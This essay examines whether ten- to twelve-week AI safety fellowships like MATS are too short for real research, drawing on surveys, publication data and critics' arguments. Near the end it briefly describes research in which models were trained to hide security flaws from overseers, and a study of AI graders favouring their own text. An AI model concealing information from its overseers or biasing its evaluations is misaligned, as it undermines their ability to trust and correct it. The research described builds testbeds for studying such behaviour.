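# Are ten-week AI safety fellowships too short to produce real research?

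## The programs and the complaint that they are too short

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a full-time program of eight to twelve weeks in which each newcomer in a cohort works on a research project under a mentor, who is an established researcher. People arguing about program length most often bring up MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, whose initials originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars.

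MATS asks fellows for 40 hours a week. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project and helps when it gets stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects, and housing, meals and travel. Some fellows continue afterward in a funded extension, and there are also longer residencies.

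The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a ten-week summer program in 2022. The main phase of MATS lasted eight weeks in summer 2023, ten in winter 2023-24, and twelve in both winter and summer 2026. MATS went back to ten weeks for its first autumn cohort (September 28 to December 4, 2026), as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The winter 2027 cohort will last twelve weeks again. At 40 hours a week, a twelve-week program provides 80 more hours than the 400 in a ten-week one, but the critics worry that any program of a few months is too short for serious research.

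That complaint combines three claims. The first is that deep work does not fit into ten weeks. The second is that fellows need legible output, meaning work that an outsider can quickly see and credit, so they pick projects that will yield some. The third is that people who get quick results stay in the field, while people who attack hard problems and get nowhere drop out. Each problem would need a different remedy. More weeks would help if fellows lack time, but if the problem is what they are rewarded for, more weeks might just mean more of the same papers.

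### A walk around the posters

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, published *AI safety undervalues founders* on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the field should raise the status of people who start organizations. In the comments, a researcher who mentors for MATS wrote that a large majority of the projects at the latest cohort's poster session struck them as "shallow". The mentor granted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but wanted to see people trying to understand deeply how intelligence works, and few of the projects seemed to be heading in that direction at all. The mentor named one exception, a fellow whose core assumptions the mentor thought were wrong.

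This is weak evidence. It is one mentor's impression from what the mentor admitted was a quick skim, with no scoring or comparison group. The mentor also used "deep" to mean a particular kind of science, so a careful test of a monitoring tool might well have counted as shallow. The remark about direction is still informative. A shortage of weeks explains why fellows don't finish deep projects, but it explains less well why they don't start them, unless they rule out from the start any project they couldn't present by week ten.

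The mentor's own model of a better approach makes the time claim look weaker still. It was an internship in 2017 with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, which consisted of sitting around and thinking about AI safety for three months. Some blog posts came out of it, and nothing particularly legible. The mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking later on, while conceding that credit is hard to assign. Three months is about the length of a MATS main phase, so whatever made the internship better, it wasn't extra weeks. (It doesn't show that deep work fits into three months either, since the mentor claimed no deep result from it. At most it suggests that a few months without pressure for output can change how someone works afterward.)

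### Who wants the quick projects

The mentor blamed incentives, because legible projects help fellows' careers most even when mentors want them to think carefully. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows named publication record and funding as their biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety, and *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* also reports that a lack of publications remained a problem. In another LessWrong discussion, one junior researcher thought a single good paper was well worth having for credibility, but said that almost everyone at that stage keeps producing papers for longer than they should. This researcher would have stopped sooner without short-term grants, which make visible progress important. On this account, much of the pressure fellows feel comes from what they will face after the fellowship.

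As a remedy, the mentor chose fellows for a recent cohort who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling they had to produce anything legible, but had no results to report yet. MATS already has streams of this sort. MATS's *Richard Ngo*, a description of one mentor's stream, says that Ngo offers "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory" work and selects mainly for clarity of reasoning. Such streams may be scarce. A would-be applicant with no technical background, replying to the "shallow" comment, had found it very hard to identify mentors with room for someone who just wanted to think and write until a thesis emerged, because most seemed to want particular hypotheses tested. Fellows in exploratory streams get the same number of weeks as everyone else but face different expectations, so we would learn more about incentives from comparing the two groups than from another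 poster session. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who choose exploratory streams differ from the rest to begin with.

Fellows also don't choose their problems alone. Their projects develop from mentors' research agendas, and MATS chooses the mentors. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors working on real problems in technical alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue intended goals) and replacing them with people working on easy, useless problems.

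Kidd replied that the charge concerned two mentors. Both had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research program, and one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Kidd thought both did important research and said the decision was tough. He said MATS made it with advice from a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' fields, and with feedback from past fellows. The critic confirmed that they had meant these two cases, regretted singling MATS out, and called it the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered. But the critic still argued that deferring to a committee is no excuse if the field as a whole has its priorities wrong.

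That dispute would be the same if the program lasted a year. Kidd also says that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, generally machine-learning experiments, and less about the fellow's grasp of AI safety strategy. Kidd considers this a good thing.

### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, states the selection claim most fully in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He borrows the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Streetlighting here means choosing a problem because it is tractable rather than because it matters most.

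In the example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university, and each enters MATS or a similar program, or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone or something has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. By the end, Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying. It is easy to check whether Bob has outputs but very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive. If this happens with a few hundred newcomers, most of the field ends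 up working on whatever yields outputs.

A longer program would postpone the selection without changing its outcome, and might even sharpen it. If Alice and Bob both had a year, Bob would produce more tangible results. Alice has already concluded that she isn't making progress, and the story stipulates that she is right. Wentworth considers an Alice who stays on, and she still makes no progress until she burns out or funders notice that she has nothing to show. After twelve months, funders would be comparing the same two people with a wider gap between them.

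The story would end differently in a twelve-month program if some people like Alice would find a foothold in month eight, since a three-month program would already have lost them. Wentworth seems to expect few such people among typical recruits. He puts the skill needed at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, says from his own attempts at training people that nothing substitutes for years of technical study, and recommends recruiting different people. The ending would also change if funders stopped asking for outputs along the way, because someone with a year's unconditional support has fewer occasions to look like a failure than someone who must reapply every few months. That benefit comes from having no checkpoints, so a long program could easily lose it by adding them.

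Program length matters even less in Wentworth's second mechanism. A third newcomer, Carol, starts on ELK and reaches the core of the problem. She sees no starting point within the first few seconds, so she turns back to something easier and finds her reasons afterward. Because this flinch takes only seconds, it will happen as readily in a two-year residency as in a ten-week fellowship.

Wentworth's argument depends on Bob's work being beside the point, which he mostly assumes. He notes that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A hostile reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability. A friendlier reviewer liked the account of flinching but doubted that alignment should be a field aimed at one big problem, since well-developed curiosity and research taste can also lead to great work. Another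 commenter thought Alice might be making a big mistake, because even if ELK has no worst-case solution, one that worked for a large class of systems, such as neural networks, could be enough.

Kidd observed, in replies collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, that new research directions often emerge from iterating on old ones, which makes Bob's toy results less of a dead end. He also rejected Wentworth's picture of the typical recruit as a standard science undergraduate who arrives through a student club. The 90 MATS fellows in summer 2024 had a median age of 27, and 12 had finished a PhD while 11 were working on one. Wentworth held that people working on foundational problems are more able, based on how smart they seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. Neither man's evidence settles which people can make progress on which problems.

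Alice's few months can also be read more favorably. She found out quickly, for the cost of a short stipend, that a famous problem was not for her, and moved to work she might do better. That is a success for a program meant to test fit, though not for one meant to produce ELK researchers.

### A weak project as good training

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter told a physicist that MATS was plausibly worth doing even if the project proved useless, because a fellow can hear the arguments for different research directions, dispute them with other people, and drop the streetlight work afterward. Tsvi, a skeptic, countered that a useless project uses up motivation and hope that could have gone into actual research, and puts the fellow in a social setting that pushes them toward streetlighting long after the program ends. Tsvi would rather give such a person $30,000 a year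 to think about the problem from scratch.

Kidd sided with the case for training. He thinks good mentorship and peers who attack one's ideas are incredibly valuable to new researchers. He also thinks it is common and worthwhile for MATS fellows to try something that apparent experts value, learning that subfield well and a dozen others a little. He agreed with Tsvi that fellows ideally shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and he wanted some of them to have one to two years of unconditional funding. Kidd has also written that producing a researcher takes a long time, has a high dropout rate, and often requires an apprenticeship in knowledge that is hard to put into words. If so, it is a little odd to judge the first ten weeks by the poster at the end of them. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* took the same view of that program, which admits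 more junior people, saying that its projects are weaker and that it is better to think of it as early education.

The training defense is hard to refute when it is stated loosely, because any weak project can count as practice. It becomes testable once someone specifies what former fellows should be doing two or three years later.

### What "real research" could mean

Some of the disagreement is over the word "real". By the least demanding standard, a finished paper is enough. Ten or twelve weeks can sometimes yield one if the question is small and the mentor has it ready on day one. A stricter standard is peer review, in which outside researchers judge whether the work is good enough for a journal or conference. Their decision may arrive months after the final symposium. A third standard is whether other researchers use the result or change their plans because of it. Citations measure this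 roughly, but they accumulate slowly and favor crowded topics.

Another standard is progress on a central problem, which is what Wentworth and the mentor at the poster session care about. There is no agreed way to measure this, because the people who would judge it disagree about which problems are central. Bob could publish in a good venue, collect citations and still fail by this standard. By the mentor's own account, the 2017 internship produced little that would count under any of the four standards.

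Most of the available data concern papers and peer review, including publication counts, conference acceptances, and forecasts. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, for example, reports mentors' predictions about which fellows could publish a top conference paper within a year.

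## What fellows and mentors report in surveys

In summer 2022, three programs that paid newcomers to study existential risks (threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future) asked their fellows the same questions. SERI's program lasted ten weeks, as did CERI's in Cambridge, England, while CHERI's in Switzerland lasted eight. Nearly 80 fellows took part, and they worked on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so their answers are evidence about short research fellowships in general more than about AI safety.

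### More skill but no more comfort

At the start and end of the program, the organizers asked fellows to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel taking on a significant research project. Such a project would last at least a year and require them to come up with significant ideas alone, though a mentor would be available. The average hardly changed, because many fellows' ratings rose a little and a few fell a lot. At the end, the organizers also asked how much the program had developed fellows' research skills, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length. The average answer was 5.7, and learning to do research ranked near the top of what fellows had found most valuable.

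So fellows apparently learned research skills but didn't feel more ready to do research. One commenter wondered whether most had felt comfortable with research from the start, which would leave little room for their comfort to increase. Others suggested that fellows had improved but had also learned how hard research is, or that they hadn't improved and wanted to believe the summer had been worth it. Fellows may also have had a low opinion of academic internships, or never have done one.

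A high starting point can't explain the few steep drops. Those fit better with people discovering what a year of research would demand of them, and in that case both answers could be accurate: someone can pick up useful methods in ten weeks and come away with a more sober view of the next fifty. The organizers also asked about comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organization, as a rough control. It rose more than comfort with research in all three programs, though none of them set out to teach it. (Fellows started lower on that question, so they had more room to rise.)

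The survey data are limited. Fifty people answered the final survey, but the organizers could match only 25 of them to their answers from the start, because fellows had to recreate an anonymous code each time and many skipped a round. The skill question compares the fellowships with internships of the same length, so a 5.7 suggests that the fellowships were a slightly better way to spend a summer, but it doesn't show whether a summer is long enough.

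Several commenters wanted a measure of skill other than fellows' own ratings. Gilmore, Vieyra and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship between Undergraduate Research Participation and Subsequent Research Performance*, had trained raters score research proposals by 58 new graduate students in science and engineering. Students with more semesters of undergraduate research wrote somewhat better proposals, but the correlation was only 0.29, so more than nine tenths of the variation in scores was unexplained. Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact...*, compared one-year and two-year programs of similar content at a California university. The two-year students were more likely to publish (26.1%, against 9.7% of the one-year students) and rated their research skills a little higher. The groups didn't differ significantly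 in grades, awards or enrollment in graduate school. Students weren't randomly assigned to the programs, and a second year is a much bigger change than two extra weeks. Vu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which students' ratings of their own data-analysis skills peaked after a first summer, fell during the following year and then recovered, so a survey in week ten might measure fellows' confidence at its peak. Mentoring may matter more than length. In *Factors Influencing Student Gains from Undergraduate Research Experiences at a Hispanic-Serving Institution*, a survey of 227 student researchers in Texas, longer placements were associated with larger self-reported gains in two of three areas, but the quality of the relationship with the mentor was the strongest predictor in all three.

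### Ratings from inside MATS

Sixty fellows took part in the eight-week MATS program of summer 2023. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that fellows rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. They gave about 7 for their improvement at steering a research project independently and 5.9 for explaining how their research would reduce the risks from AI. All three scales began at "no improvement" or "no change", so fellows could not report getting worse.

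MATS did ask fellows about their knowledge of the field at both the beginning and end of the main phase, and the average score rose by 1.75 points. Two fellows' scores fell by a point. A former fellow said this could reflect a real loss, because MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. That narrower focus seems reasonable if it gave them more depth.

MATS asked fellows in its ten-week winter 2023-24 program to rate all four abilities before and after. The average rating rose by 1.53 points for technical skill, 1.93 for knowledge of the field, 1.35 for research taste (judging which directions to pursue and when to drop one), and 1.25 for the ability to explain how the research would help. Only the gains in knowledge of the field can be compared between the eight-week and ten-week programs, and they differ by 0.18 points. That difference can't be credited to the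 two extra weeks, because the fellows were different people and many of the summer group had just taken a course on the field when they gave their first rating.

Mentors rated fellows higher than one might expect for beginners. In summer 2023, they rated fellows' technical skill 7.0 on average, on a scale where 5 meant average for a researcher in that area. They rated fellows' ability to steer their own research 7.1, where 7 meant that the fellow could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. If mentors took the scale literally, a typical fellow had more technical skill after eight weeks than a typical researcher in the same area. Selection could account for much of this, since MATS had admitted about 15% of applicants. There were no first-week ratings for comparison, so we can't tell how much the program added. Some mentors didn't answer, and those who did had different standards.

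The headline figure also depends on how each mentor uses the scale. In 94% of cases, mentors rated their support for a fellow's research continuing at 7 or higher. One reader objected that people tend to inflate such scores, so a 7 or 8 often means little more than neutral. A MATS mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. The reader partly agreed. Mentors gave 46% of the projects a 9 or 10, which is impressive under either interpretation.

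#### Publications as an obstacle and as a forecast

At the end of summer 2023, 75% of fellows counted their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fellows may have learned about obstacles they had underestimated, or become more aware of this one after dealing with others. In winter 2023-24 the share fell during the program but was still over 60% at the end. MATS thought the winter fellows had probably focused more deliberately on publishable work, whereas the summer fellows had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish.

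If MATS is right, the improvement helped fellows with the obstacle they named most often, but through the behavior that critics complain about. The 75% might even be partly a good sign. In the discussion of the summer results, a member of the MATS team wrote that some mentors deliberately play down output and encourage fellows to pivot often, to develop better taste. Fellows of such mentors would finish with little to show and would be right to report a weak publication record.

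In winter 2023-24, MATS also asked mentors what each fellow would be likely to achieve within the next year if the fellow wanted to. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 fellows they evaluated (77%) could get a first-author paper into a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and nine could found a new research organization.

The 77% is a forecast, not a count of papers, and only tracked publication counts can test it. It covers a full year, about five times as long as the main phase, and sets aside whether the fellow would choose to write the paper. The forecasters had picked these fellows and worked with them, and they tended to rate the fellows' technical skill and knowledge of the field more highly than the fellows did themselves. Even if every prediction came true, the result would show only what people selected by MATS can do in a year.

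Far fewer mentors reported that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS's interpretation is that this was mainly because first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. The finding concerns mentors' agendas, not whether fellows learned anything, but MATS is conceding that ten weeks often produces less research than an experienced researcher expects. One mentor, however, expected the MATS projects to lead to at least one high-impact paper at a top conference.

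### What alumni report later

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during the program or since. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. These posts can contain excellent research, but they don't need a reviewer's approval. MATS also reports that 75% of fellows who took the 2024 extension published in some form.

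Only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni answered, and the 68% of respondents who had published comes to about 49 people. If none of the alumni who didn't answer had published, the true share would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. I would guess it is somewhere below 68%, because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

Seventy-eight percent of alumni said these publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose each answer, and nearly all of them could have chosen "possibly". Fewer thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), or had made its quality much higher (8%). The quality figure may be low because alumni who believe the work wouldn't exist without MATS have nothing to compare it with.

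Some written answers describe short projects that grew into longer ones. One alumnus had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into their PhD project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research from MATS. One answer supports the critics. A former machine-learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder and the pace was slower.

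When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, it received 123 replies and analyzed 106. Alumni credited the program with these benefits:

| What MATS gave them | Alumni naming it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

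MATS's written summary ranks skill below connections and credentials, but its own counts put skill narrowly first. The summary would be easier to defend if résumés and references were counted together as credentials, for a total of 51 mentions. But some alumni named more than one benefit, so those mentions could come from far fewer than 51 people. Separating credentials from the other benefits matters for program length because a line on a résumé is probably worth about as much after ten weeks as after twelve, while skill and connections should keep growing.

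In the 2025 replies, alumni who continued into an extension reported a publication more often than those who left after the main phase. From the summer 2024 program, 10 of the 12 who continued reported one, compared with 7 of the 11 who left. From winter 2024-25, it was 15 of 20 compared with 7 of 10. A couple of different answers would erase either gap, and the gaps may partly reflect how MATS chooses who gets an extension. Time since the program seems to make more difference. Only 12 of 33 respondents from summer 2025, who answered during the program or soon after it, reported a publication.

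MATS treats the whole survey as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are likelier to reply.

### Where the weeks go

Ratings give little information about how fellows spend their time, but one fellow in the twelve-week program that ran from January to March 2026 published a detailed account. The fellow's team spent about five of the twelve weeks looking for a project they could get excited about and running small experiments to see whether ideas were viable. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams spent no more than two weeks considering one or two projects before starting work.

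The table below shows how much time those habits would leave for the project itself. The last column also subtracts an assumed two weeks for writing up and presenting, which is not much time for a paper.

| Weeks spent finding a project | Weeks left out of twelve | Weeks left out of ten | Weeks left out of ten, less two for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

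A shorter program therefore hurts exploratory teams the most. If teams spend two weeks writing in either program, a team that starts its project on the first day would lose a fifth of its time for experiments by going from twelve weeks to ten. A team that explores for five weeks first would lose two fifths and have three weeks left. In practice it would probably explore less, and the two lost weeks could decide whether it has time to look for its own question.

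Fellows can make up some of the time by working longer. This fellow usually worked from around nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and initially described 10 to 12 hours a day as typical, though most of the other fellows who later commented on this disagreed. Getting more feedback is harder. The team presented its results to its mentors for just under an hour every Thursday, and those meetings often led the team to drop one line of experiments and start another. Mentors also answered messages between meetings, but three weeks of experiments would still allow only about three full rounds of criticism.

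Being in a cohort also saved the fellow some time, because conversations with other people at MATS steered them away from two ideas that other researchers were already pursuing.

A mentor who arrives with a project can spare a fellow almost all of the search for one. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or worked on a project their mentor assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between. SERI and CERI both ran ten-week programs, but in the 2022 survey nearly all SERI fellows attributed less than half of their project idea to themselves, while most CERI fellows attributed more than half.

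Deadlines within the program also put pressure on fellows to choose a project early. One alumnus complained in the 2024 MATS survey that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. In summer 2023, MATS used fellows' grades on the midpoint research plan to help decide who would get an extension. If a ten-week program followed the same schedule, a team that explored for five weeks would have to hand in its plan just as it was choosing a project.

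## Publication records with and without an extension

MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows who stayed on after its winter 2023-24 program for an extension from April 1 to July 25, 2024. Almost all had wanted the extension to continue their projects. They felt that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. They had spent the main phase learning about AI safety and starting a project, and they used the extension to finish experiments and write papers. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced legible work.

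Everyone in that sample had asked for more time. A fellow who wrapped up a small project in March and took a job wouldn't be in it, so the interviews can't tell us how common it is to run out of weeks. The calendar does give a rough idea of how many more weeks the continuing fellows needed. The submission deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fell on May 22, and MATS describes such deadlines as important milestones for extension fellows. Anyone who met it had used the ten weeks of the main phase and about seven more. That is too long for even a twelve-week program, but it is a lot less than a year. (Four extra months didn't satisfy everyone, either. Fellows divided equally into those whose output fell below, met and exceeded their expectations.)

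The 75% of extension fellows who later published in some form include people whose output was a blog post or a codebase. MATS gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work but is inconsistent about which group this is a percentage of. In its summary, MATS applies it to the fellows who published, which would make it about 43% of all extension fellows. Further down, MATS applies it to the total cohort. The follow-up, about five months after the extension ended, had responses from 18 of 36 fellows, so the two readings differ by only two or three respondents.

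MATS also concluded that it should keep encouraging extension fellows to aim for publications and produce legible work. That will not reassure critics who blame incentives. But one fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension because it "gives you more time to explore independently".

### Fellows who left and fellows who stayed

A larger set of numbers comes from *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data that isn't on MATS's own site. An overview dated May 10, 2026 describes 31 such analyses, all run on anonymized records and meant to inform admissions for the autumn 2026 cohort. The publication analysis uses a tracker of alumni publications and counts each person once, under their latest cohort.

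Some row labels end in .0 and others in .1. The .1 rows appear to be fellows who continued into an extension. MATS called the 2024 extension "5.1", and the MATS alumnus profile *Jesse Hoogland* uses "3.0 and 3.1" the same way. The 8.1 row has 75 people, which matches MATS's 2025 announcement that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest program were continuing.

The table shows how many people in each group had at least one publication in the tracker.

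| Program | Left after the main phase | Continued into an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In all four programs, fellows who continued were more likely to have published. If the two groups had been equally likely to publish, a pooled gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

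The records are incomplete, though. Thirty-six fellows took the 2024 extension, but the table lists only 25. Some of the other 11 may be in another row because they returned for a later program. If all 11 are missing from the table and none of them published, the publication rate for that extension falls from 76% to 53%, about the same as for the fellows who left.

The gap is also narrower for citations than for publications, at least in the older programs. Winter 2023-24 fellows who continued averaged 45.9 citations, against 41.7 for those who left. For summer 2024, the averages were 37.8 and 33.0. I wouldn't read much into either comparison, because a single paper with 450 citations would add about 17 to the average of a group of 26.

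### How selection could produce the whole gap

Here is a made-up example. Suppose MATS fellows come in two kinds. Strong fellows publish 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, and an extension makes no difference to either. Suppose also that 87.5% of the fellows who continue are strong, compared with 48% of those who leave. The publication rates would then be:

- Continued: 0.875 × 80% + 0.125 × 40% = 75%
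- Left: 0.48 × 80% + 0.52 × 40% = 59%

These match the real rates, even though the extension in the example has no effect. I chose the inputs to get this match, so the example shows only that selection alone could produce the real rates. That would take a lot of selection, because with groups of the actual sizes, about three quarters of the strong fellows would have to continue and only about a quarter of the others.

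Sorting on that scale is plausible, because MATS awards extensions based on mentors' endorsements and a review of fellows' work in the main phase. Some fellows also apparently arrive more likely to publish than others. The unsigned analysis used information from fellows' applications to predict who would publish. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, its models would pick the right one 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publication record. Those percentages are likely too high, because the analysis tested each model on the same small group used to build it.

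Selection can also work in the other direction. A fellow hired by a lab straight out of the main phase might skip the extension and then spend two years on work the lab never publishes. Enough cases like that would make extensions look less useful than they are. Comparing applicants who narrowly won an extension with those who narrowly missed one would help, but MATS turned down only 14 people in 2024, so the comparison would need several years of data.

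### Time since the program

By the date of the overview, fellows from summer 2024 had had almost two years to publish, and fellows from summer 2025 less than one. Summer 2025 supplies 42% of the fellows who continued but only 18% of those who left, so it lowers the pooled figure for those who continued (75%) more than the figure for those who left (59%). If we compare fellows only within their own program and average the four gaps, weighted by program size, the difference grows from 15.4 to 19.4 percentage points.

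Correcting for time since the program widens the publication gap between continuing fellows and the others, so time does not explain why continuing fellows published more. It also does not explain all the variation between programs. Fellows from winter 2023-24 had the longest to publish, but their rates with and without an extension are both lower than those for the next two programs.

Time matters more for interpreting the 59%. The tracker includes everything that had come out by the time of the count, so the figure doesn't measure the share of fellows who can finish a paper in a ten-week main phase with no extension. Someone who left MATS in March 2024 could have finished the project during a PhD, on a grant or at weekends, or published something from a later job.

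The winter 2026 cohort is closer to a test of the main phase alone. Of its 87 fellows, 12 (14%) had a publication. They had less time to publish than the roughly six months given in the unsigned analysis. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program ran from January 5 to March 27, so the count took place about six weeks after the main phase ended and four months after it began. There is no separate row for an extension yet, so the 87 include people who would later continue into one.

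Fourteen percent is low, which supports the fellows who said that ten weeks had left them far from publication, although the fellows counted here had twelve. The share who publish from the project they began in January could still rise, because six weeks is barely enough to turn finished experiments into a paper, and some mentors hold a paper back for a conference deadline. A count of the same 87 people in 2028 would be much more informative, particularly if it recorded when each project started.

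### Two projects from start to publication

The tracker totals don't show when anyone did the work, but for a few papers we can reconstruct it.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a language model trained on a fact stated in one order often can't use it in the reverse order. They trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a fictitious composer. The largest model could get the name right 97% of the time when a question followed the order of the training sentences, but its accuracy was close to zero when the order was reversed. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

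The paper acknowledges support from SERI MATS, as the program was then called, "across the duration of this project". MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, a profile of one of the paper's authors, traces the work to the winter 2022-23 cohort, in a stream led by Owain Evans. According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, that program ran for six weeks online and two months in Berkeley, which is longer than ten weeks. The work continued well after the program ended. The team downloaded its list of celebrities on June 28, 2023, was still preparing the manuscript in August, and released the paper in September, roughly nine months after the start of the project if it began around New Year.

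Two of the researchers noticed the reversal effect while working on *Taken out of context* (2023), a study by nearly the same team of whether models can act on facts that appear only in their training data. That paper mentions the effect among its limitations and suggestions for future work. The experiments in *The Reversal Curse* are fairly simple, and a fellow given the question on the first day might have finished them in ten weeks. But nobody could have assigned it then, because the question came out of a longer project on something else. A program whose fellows disperse after week ten would lose discoveries of this kind. The team was also unusually experienced for a fellowship. Stickland, for example, was finishing a PhD in machine learning.

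*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) took much less time. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the team tested whether a model prefers its own writing because it recognizes it. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other writers' text better than chance. When they trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own text also grew. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists Arjun Panickssery as a fellow in the winter 2023-24 cohort. The paper came out in April 2024, the month the extension began. Unless the project started before the program, it took at most the ten-week main phase and a few more weeks.

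That fast paper has 449 citations on MATS's page, while three others from the same cohort have two each. The fast paper's question was narrow, and the team could test it on existing models, so the project suited a short program. I picked both examples from MATS's successes, so they show that a short program can produce work other researchers use, but not how often that happens. They still make it hard to claim that ten weeks is always too short.

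### 215 papers and 17,000 citations

MATS reported in 2026 that it had supported over 630 researchers, who had coauthored more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations. Its website lists an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. These totals show that fellows publish work that others read, but they are much weaker evidence about program length, because they include work from main phases of different lengths and from extensions of four months to a year. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

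They also give MATS full credit for papers that many people helped produce. The most cited paper from the winter 2022-23 cohort, a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has 757 citations and 19 authors, one of whom MATS lists as a fellow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) credits the Alignment Research Center with making the project "possible at all" and also thanks several other programs. One of its eight authors was a MATS fellow. MATS had a larger role in other papers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes the whole project as part of MATS, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) thanks MATS for paying stipends to two authors, one of whom led the work.

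Citations also keep accumulating after the research is over. In January 2026 MATS counted more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations. By June it had over 200 papers and 12,300 citations, according to a notice circulated by DMANET (2026), a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists. Between January and the latest figures, the number of papers rose by about a third while citations more than doubled. Most of the new citations probably went to papers that already existed in January, so the increase doesn't mean that fellows' research got better.

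Citations also don't measure depth in the critics' sense. Two papers from the winter 2022-23 cohort, on steering language models by adjusting their internal activity as they run, have 475 and 671 citations. A mathematical paper from the following winter, on how long certain abstract machines take to run, has three. Far fewer researchers work on that topic, though having fewer citations doesn't make the mathematical paper deeper.

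MATS's publication list includes a paper on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gives up on in Wentworth's story. Three fellows and their coauthors released *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in October 2026. They trained models to hide security flaws that the models had found in code whenever the overseer seemed not to know the answer, so that other researchers could practice extracting the information. The paper provides a testbed but leaves the problem open, and it adds as much to the publication count as a solution would.

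## Extensions, residencies and grants: what longer support offers and costs

An extension is the most direct answer to the claim that fellows run out of time. In 2023 MATS ran one from September 18 to January 1 and accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS based its decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the midpoint research plan, and whether the fellow had already found outside money. In 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants using much the same criteria. The outside money generally came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations and made small grants.

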